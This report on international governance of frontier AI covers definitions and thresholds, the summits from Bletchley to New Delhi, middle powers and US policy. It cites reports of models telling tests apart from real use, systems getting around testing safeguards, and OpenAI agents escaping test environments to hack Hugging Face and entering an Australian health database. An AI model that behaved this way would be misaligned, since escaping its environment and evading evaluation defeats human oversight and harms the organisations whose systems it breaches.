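# Middle powers, the United States and international rules for frontier AI

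## Frontier AI, middle powers and the kinds of international rule

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Since 2023 governments have argued about whether these models need international rules, how binding the rules should be and who should write them. Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and several others want governments to coordinate, though they disagree about how much. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, prefers light, industry-led rules and rejects what its officials call global governance of AI, by which they usually mean international control.

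### What makes a model "frontier"

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that frontier AI has no settled definition. The choice of definition determines which companies a rule would cover. The most common approach compares models with one another. The companies that signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) counted a general-purpose model as frontier if it matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the first AI summit in 2023, uses nearly the same test. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier without changing, because newer models overtake it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field in March 2023. It scores about 126 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached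 154.

An older definition is based on potential danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They chose "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to test before anyone knows what the tests will find. Their definition excludes narrow systems, even lethal ones, such as a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to find toxic molecules. They admitted that it was too imprecise to put into a law.

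Lawmakers have set thresholds based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they want something they can count. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting duty at 10²⁶. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it above the EU threshold. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, falls below the threshold at about 4 × 10²⁴, yet it scores 13 points higher than GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed compute only as a first filter, for roughly this reason.

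The alternative is a capability threshold, where extra duties begin once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release.

### The harms, and why they cross borders

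Governments that want coordination mostly cite cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the evidence for these is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, but financial authorities are worried. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, expects attacks that may be faster, larger and more sophisticated, according to Norges Bank's *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models*. Norges Bank, which is Norway's central bank, backed the warning.

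The main evidence on biological weapons is that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. This does not show that a novice could make one. The novice would still need materials and laboratory skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to judge how much those barriers hold people back.

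Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which leaders signed in September 2026, says that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents fall short of a full loss of control, though a system would probably have to do both things before one occurred.

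None of these harms stays in the country where a company trained the model. A developer in California can release a model to users on every continent on the same day. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can never recall them. National law can forbid the sale of an unsafe model within a country, but a criminal abroad can still use that model to attack the country's hospitals.

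The companies that could prevent this are mostly in the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. Hardware is even more unevenly distributed. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

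This also gives other countries reason to worry about access. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). A government in Ottawa or Tokyo therefore wants both safer American models and reliable access to them, and pushing too hard for safety carries some risk to access.

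### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power is a state or bloc with significant diplomatic or economic weight but no leading frontier AI industry like that of the United States or China. Writers use the term loosely. Brookings applies it to Europe, Japan and South Korea without formally defining it. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, applies it to almost every country that is not a great power, including small ones. Uppsala University (2026) prefers the term "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies, and argues that they should pool computing power, energy, talent and data and build competitive frontier models together. Brookings is more doubtful, arguing that no coalition of them can match American spending.

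The EU is hard to classify as a middle power. It isn't a state, but it has a single market of some 450 million people and a binding law for frontier models, a combination no ordinary middle power has. Brookings concedes that access to this market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The EU would be in the top rank if power were measured by the ability to make foreign companies follow rules.

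The EU ranks lower when measured by what it can build. It has only a 5% share of computing capacity, and its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, has trailed Google. Mistral's Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, while a Google model from the same month scored about 142. The EU's members also disagree with one another. When the United States set up Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, France at first opposed EU participation, and the bloc joined only in late June 2026. Brookings concludes that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". That understates the power of a law that foreign companies have to obey, but the June cut-off supports the basic point, because no European rule could have kept those models running. The EU therefore belongs among the middle powers here, though it has by far the most legal weight of them.

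### A ladder of coordination

"International rules" can mean anything from a short statement of shared hopes to a body of inspectors. They can be ranked by how much freedom of action governments must give up.

1. Shared principles state common aims and create no legal duties. In Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their dedication to international cooperation on AI. The United States was one of the ten.
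2. Voluntary codes tell companies what to do but leave them free to ignore it. The commitments that developers signed at the same summit ask them, among other things, to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks of their models. No court enforces this.
3. Common testing methods let one laboratory's result mean the same thing in another. To find out whether a model helps people make a weapon, for instance, testers compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet, and the answer depends on who the volunteers are and how long they get. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an early step: it lists shared research priorities, with evaluations near the top, and leaves the agreed tests for later.
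4. Incident sharing means that governments and developers warn each other when a model fails or someone misuses it. At a meeting on 9 November 2026, which Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, describes, governments and AI companies made a pledge of this kind in Paris.
5. Mutual recognition of tests goes further, because a government accepts another's result and does not repeat the work. The plainest example comes from medicine: the EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories. For AI, it would mean that a model which had passed a British test need not sit the same one in Canada.
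6. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. A narrower idea is a ban on specific uses or behaviours. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.
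7. An international institution with powers could check whether states and companies comply. The model people usually have in mind is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a counterpart for AI. The September 2026 call asks UN members to explore something similar.

The order is approximate, because a treaty can be so vague that it demands less than a good voluntary code, and governments may well share incident reports before they agree on a single test.

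A government can accept one level of international commitment and refuse the next. Of the eleven parties to the Seoul Declaration, only five are among the first signatories of the September 2026 call: Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the EU, through the President of the European Commission. France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States are not. A missing signature is weak evidence of what a government objects to, because the call combines mandatory testing, incident reporting and a possible new institution, and leaders could not sign only part of it. For example, although the United Kingdom was not among the first signatories, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20,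 a group of large economies.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about "regulating AI internationally" often mix up three questions: how strict a country's own law is, whether rules should match across borders, and whether an international body should have authority over anyone. A government's answer to one does not settle the others.

Countries' rules can match without being strict. Two countries with no AI law have matching rules, so a call for harmony is not a call for tough regulation, and American companies that dislike regulation may still want it to be the same everywhere. Rules can also work together without being identical, which officials call interoperability. One country might set its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations and another at 10²⁶, and both could accept the same test report from a developer. Liu uses the term "functional equivalence" for a stronger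 version of interoperability, in which different rules and technical methods produce equally good security and accountability.

How much authority an international body should have is a separate question from how strict the rules should be. A government with a strict law and a capable regulator may see no need for a world body that could overrule it. A small country with hardly any AI law may want one badly, because it cannot test a frontier model by itself. The signatories of the September call had such countries in mind when they asked for access to "trusted evaluation" in all regions. Strict rules can also apply across borders without a central authority to run them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that countries could allow the newest AI chips to be sold only to buyers that join a scheme of national regulation.

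The American position likewise has separable parts. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) records a federal shift toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, so even the strictness of American law depends on the level of government. A US official could also oppose any UN regulator but welcome British acceptance of an American test.

### Who belongs to which forum

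Four organisations come up again and again, and they differ most in whether the United States and China have a seat.

| Forum | Members | United States | China | What it mainly produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States | Member | Outside | Joint statements and voluntary codes |
| OECD | Close to forty countries, mostly wealthy democracies | Member | Outside | Non-binding recommendations, shared data and reporting |
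| Council of Europe | 46 European states, among them every EU member, the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine | Observer | Outside | Treaties, which non-members may also join |
| United Nations | 193 states | Member, with a veto in the Security Council | Member, with a veto in the Security Council | Resolutions, treaties and new agencies |

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, despite the similar names. The EU takes part in G7 meetings and in the OECD's work without being a full member of either. At the UN it is an observer with no vote, so its influence there depends on getting its 27 member governments to vote the same way.

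## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Much of the argument over frontier AI has taken place outside those four organisations, at a series of summits with no fixed membership. A different government hosts each one, invites the guests and leads the drafting. At the first, in November 2023, governments issued a declaration warning of catastrophic harm from frontier models. The declaration from the fourth, in February 2026, does not contain the word "risk", and more than three times as many countries endorsed it as had endorsed the first.

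| Summit | Endorsers of the main texts | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
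| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park: a shared warning

Rishi Sunak's government convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its aim as "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". The British limited attendance to 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

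*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments at the summit were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said they were worried before anything had gone wrong because nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made it hard to predict.

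The promises were much weaker than the warning. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances, while "collaborating as appropriate". Developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the text did not require anyone to test a model. The agreement reached only the lowest level of coordination, which is shared principles. Still, the United States and China both endorsed the same paragraph about catastrophic harm, which they have not done at any later summit.

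Bletchley also led to the world's first AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both of which the UK government announced in a statement to Parliament. The institute, now under a slightly different name, still tests models. The report became the International AI Safety Report, which had a new edition in 2026.

### Seoul: thresholds for severe risk

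South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They widened the agenda from safety alone to safety, innovation and inclusivity, which leaders called "interrelated goals" in texts the Australian Government published. Leaders also signed a statement of intent to build an international network for the science of AI safety, and national safety institutes formed one that November.

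The ministers' statement was more specific about severe risk than anything else the four summits produced. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not join this one, while Mexico and New Zealand joined without having endorsed the Bletchley text. Ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks became severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. CSIS's account of what governments agreed in Paris nine months later includes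 no similar commitment.

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, each agreeing to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

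The company first sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples, such as a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. The company then checks its models against the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also tracks how close each model is to a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company has to apply safeguards that bring the remaining risk back below it. If no safeguard can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

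That last promise is strong because it covers building the model as well as selling it. But the company has a lot of control over whether it ever applies. It picks the threshold, with its home government contributing only "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and it can withhold details that are too commercially sensitive. The drafters did at least add that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest thresholds.

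Just before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had signed: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the American evaluation group METR.

### Paris: the United States and the United Kingdom decline

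President Emmanuel Macron wanted a bigger and more cheerful event. France named it the AI Action Summit, co-chaired it with India, and brought more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Macron sought investment as well as agreement, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS points out that having so many participants made consensus much harder to reach.

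The result was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. One of its priorities, as Reuters quoted it, was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety was only one of seven qualities listed. Signatories also wanted to narrow the digital divide between countries, limit AI's environmental impact and study its effects on jobs. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 63 signatories, including China.

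The United States gave no formal reason for not signing the Paris text. Reuters reported that it "did not immediately explain" its decision, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to set out its reasons. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit comes closest to an official explanation. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (GZERO, 2025) quotes him as saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned against heavy regulation. The speech explains the American mood better than the refusal to sign, because the Paris text was hardly about safety and regulated nobody. CSIS gives a more plausible explanation, that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but what happened in New Delhi a year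 later makes it more believable.

The British government gave reasons for not signing. A spokesperson told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons in almost the same words. Twycross also departed from the Trump administration's position by writing that any British AI law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

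Many people doubted the British account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and a British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

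The security complaint had some basis. The statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The same note describes this as the approach of the earlier summits too, but the British had still included cyberattacks and biotechnology at Bletchley. Their objection was reasonable if they wanted those subjects back. Some safety campaigners disliked the text for similar reasons. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it because it was too vague, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

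Taken at face value, the reasons for the two refusals conflicted. The British wanted more on security and clearer global governance, while the Americans reportedly wanted less multilateralism, so one redraft probably could not have satisfied both.

The Paris summit started some new bodies, but none for testing frontier models. Founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared digital tools, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union set up a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which UNEP describes as a place for dialogue and joint projects. The signatories also agreed to connect observatories that study AI and jobs. Some European officials were unimpressed and told CSIS that they might ask for the summits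 to stop.

### New Delhi: a text the United States could sign

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was by far the largest. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the American advisory firm DGA Group, reports more than 300,000 registered delegates. India was the first host from the Global South. It wanted to spread useful AI to poorer countries, attract investment and raise its own standing.

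India also wanted as many signatures as possible. The declaration came out on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. The day before, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had explained that "we are just trying to maximize the number", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The first count was 86 countries and two organisations. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries and confirms that the United States joined, as did the United Kingdom, the rest of the G7, China and Russia. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

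They signed a very mild document. It does not contain the words "safety", "frontier" or "human rights", or the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement, "inclusive" and "sustainable". "Voluntary" appears ten times. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They mostly "take note of" the summit's new initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without endorsing it.

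Some of this resulted from softening during the preparations. DGA Group reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists Indian working groups on "safe and trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment", but the matching headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". These changes came before the summit opened, since a draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text.

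DGA Group mentions only "external pressure" and does not say who applied it. Washington is the obvious candidate, because the missing words closely match the American objections that CSIS reported from Paris. But there is no public record of the negotiation, and India may have avoided words it expected the Americans to reject.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi text addresses national security only in a line about understanding AI's "potential security aspects", and it is less clear on global governance than the Paris text because it barely mentions the subject. If those two gaps kept the United Kingdom from signing in 2025, they should have done so again in 2026. The simplest explanation is that the American position influenced Britain's decision in Paris more than the government admitted. Or ministers may have decided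 that a document this weak wasn't worth a second dispute.

The EU signed with reservations, reportedly withholding support from some deliverables that it thought duplicated UN work. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) nevertheless presented the endorsement as a way of "strengthening global AI governance". At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Kratsios (2026), said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Since the EU and the United States could both endorse the declaration despite these opposing positions, it cannot commit either to much. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is more hopeful, concluding that Washington may support international cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. One signature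 on such a text is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that the United States will still join a multilateral statement on AI.

The New Delhi summit produced modest practical results. India launched a Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that other countries can copy. The Trusted AI Commons, meant to hold open-source tools and benchmarks, had not opened to the public when DGA Group wrote. Companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and India's Sarvam signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which concern testing in more languages and data on how AI affects jobs. Critics quoted in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) thought the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

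### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set the summit's outline in August 2026, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the summit will prioritise both AI as a source of innovation, wellbeing and social progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will carry out the plan on a budget of about six million francs. Sponsors may contribute money but are to have no influence.

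Severe risk from frontier models could fit under the second priority, but the outline does not single it out. When the minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026, he stressed other goals. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants to include developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) predicts a more basic argument about whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture. The United Arab Emirates is due to host after Switzerland.

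### From safety to action to impact

The change of agenda brought in many more countries. Only 28 endorsed the Bletchley text, and most of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia had no part in it. In New Delhi the number rose to 90, and the host could put first their concerns about the cost of computing power, the lack of trained workers, and models that work badly in local languages. Some of these concerns also matter for safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. The company commitments made in New Delhi cover multilingual testing, which the Seoul commitments did not. The milder language also led the United States to join the declaration after it had refused to sign the one in Paris.

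Winning endorsements from both the United States and China meant dropping the subject the summits began with, severe risks from AI. Ministers in Seoul had planned shared thresholds for such risks, but two summits later the New Delhi declaration did not mention the risks. DGA Group found no concrete progress in New Delhi on international standards or evaluations apart from the Trusted AI Commons. Participants still discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but mostly at side events. The Chinese delegation was also small, so the two powers' endorsements did not mean that they had discussed these risks.

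As the summits moved away from severe risk, they turned mainly to adoption and investment rather than to social problems closer to home. That shift suited the hosts, the companies and the United States. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that solidarity and societal impact were never central to the agenda, even in 2023, and that organisers have now pushed them aside as well.

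Safety researchers have started to work outside the summits. DGA Group expects much of the work on global governance to shift to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and other safety-focused organisations, which want Chinese researchers and companies to take part. It also expected officials, companies and safety researchers to meet at two other conferences in 2026, one in Singapore and the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and expected China, but not the United States, to send delegations. Some governments have also acted outside the summits. In September 2026, nine months before the Geneva summit, a group of leaders issued a separate call for mandatory testing.

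## The United States' case for light rules and no global governance

The leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 want almost exactly what the Trump administration has refused since early 2025. US officials argue that early regulation protects the biggest companies and delays useful technology, that international bodies are slow and open to Chinese influence, and that the world is safer while the United States leads. Vice President JD Vance made this case in Paris in February 2025, and the White House set it out at length in *America's AI Action Plan* that July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented it to the UN Security Council in September 2025 and again on 23 September 2026.

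The administration has hardly changed its argument, but it has acted differently at home. By December 2026, it had taken two American models off the market for 18 days and persuaded six companies to promise outside audits.

### The case against early rules

Vance objected to early regulation partly because of who asks for it. He told the Paris audience that when a massive incumbent wants safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. Lawyers, documents and tests cost roughly the same whether a company has 50 employees or 50,000, so a large company can easily afford compliance that could put a start-up out of business. Vance gave the example of the EU's data protection law. He said it left small firms paying endless legal bills or risking huge fines, and that some had blocked European users instead. He also said that "the AI future is not going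 to be won by hand-wringing about safety", though he did not dismiss safety altogether.

The argument about delay is harder to answer than it looks, because regulators will probably be too cautious if they are blamed only for allowing harmful models. The victims of a harmful model can be identified, but if regulation holds up a model that would have helped find a drug two years sooner, nobody can name the patients who died waiting.

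The argument that regulation protects incumbents is weaker, at least for frontier models. Training one costs so much that most developers are already large, and lawmakers can exempt the small ones. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A law like that may slow large developers down, but it can't do much to protect them from start-ups.

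### The case against international bodies

The White House argued in its Action Plan that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and several other organisations had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also said that Chinese companies had influenced some of these efforts in the hope of shaping standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Two months later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI (Klare (2025), *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US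 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

The complaint that international talks are slow has some support, since the summits have not produced the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. But the United States is partly responsible, because it has refused to sign texts or signed only the mildest ones. It therefore can't cite the weak results as independent evidence that such talks fail.

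The worry about rivals is strongest at the UN, where China has a veto in the Security Council. At the September 2026 meeting, China's representative, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). An American official could reasonably take this as second-placed China asking for a say over the leading country's technology. But the worry about rivals does not apply to the G7 or to a deal between Washington and London. To oppose those, the administration has to rely on its other complaint, that the rules are too burdensome. Because that complaint is about the content of a particular rule, a better rule would resolve it.

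Kratsios's wording in September 2026 was a little narrower than a year earlier. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). He still ruled out international control, but his wording implied that governments would talk.

### Leadership as a form of security

GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that the White House presented winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. The country whose companies lead can find out first what new models can do and has the most time to prepare defences. Its armed forces also get the best systems. In May 2026, eight AI companies agreed to deploy their technology on the US military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald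 J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On this view, other countries gain too, because they can buy from an ally. Vance warned in Paris that doing business with suppliers from authoritarian states would let those states into a country's information infrastructure.

The best American argument against a treaty is that if it slowed American developers while China cheated, the United States would lose its lead and get nothing in return. Chinese models are only months behind, so China would not have to cheat for long to catch up.

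However, the argument assumes that the danger comes mainly from rivals, and the incidents of 2026 came from American laboratories. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. On the day Kratsios spoke in New York, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. American leadership had not protected Australia, one of America's closest allies. A defender of the US position could reply that a Chinese developer might have been more careless and less open about it, but that would still be a reason to want good controls on American models, which the middle powers are asking for.

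### From Biden's order to the fight with the states

The United States briefly required frontier developers to report to the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Developers training a model above the order's compute threshold had to tell the government about it, describe how they were protecting it and hand over the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release it.

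President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and ordered officials to write the Action Plan.

The government kept its AI testing body after the reporting duty ended. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Action Plan gave the centre the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The plan also calls for screening orders for synthetic DNA, tighter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, and research into how models work internally. So even in July 2025 the administration supported some controls. It wanted few duties on companies doing business at home but much firmer action wherever it saw a security threat.

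For everything else, Kratsios favours regulation sector by sector, as MeriTalk reported from New Delhi. The agency that approves medical devices, for example, would also regulate AI in them. This works well enough for a program that reads X-rays, but a frontier model is harder to regulate this way because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes, and no single agency is responsible for it.

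States began to fill the gap, and the administration's allies tried to stop them. Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law, but the Senate removed it, and a Republican congressman then introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium (Common Dreams). In December 2025 Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order's justification was again that start-ups would struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules.

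Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so the December executive order was mostly a threat of lawsuits and lost funding. It also invited the obvious criticism that the administration was trying to remove state rules before there was a federal rule to replace them.

### Two models off the market

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, on AI and cybersecurity, and had officials develop a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The same month his administration used a much stronger tool, export controls, which kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Fortune (2026) reported that officials worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again.

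This was a remarkable step for a government that objects to heavy regulation. Biden's order had asked developers for information, and no model left the market because of it. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim objected less to the intervention than to the lack of a settled procedure, writing that the White House "can't keep making it up as it goes along". He added that Trump's supporters might like this much executive discretion now but would not under a Democratic president.

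The review framework did not publicly settle the procedure. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and the companies agreed to let the government review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish the terms, so outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or what its thresholds are (Fortune (2026)). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In a 9 September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates thanked Trump for the administration's efforts and asked him to release the framework.

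There may be decent reasons for secrecy. A published threshold for hacking ability would show attackers what the government fears most, and might show developers how to score just below it. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Vance's warning about incumbents, because start-ups that weren't at the meeting have to guess what the government expects, which the companies there already know. Smaller laboratories have complained about this, according to Fortune.

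### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

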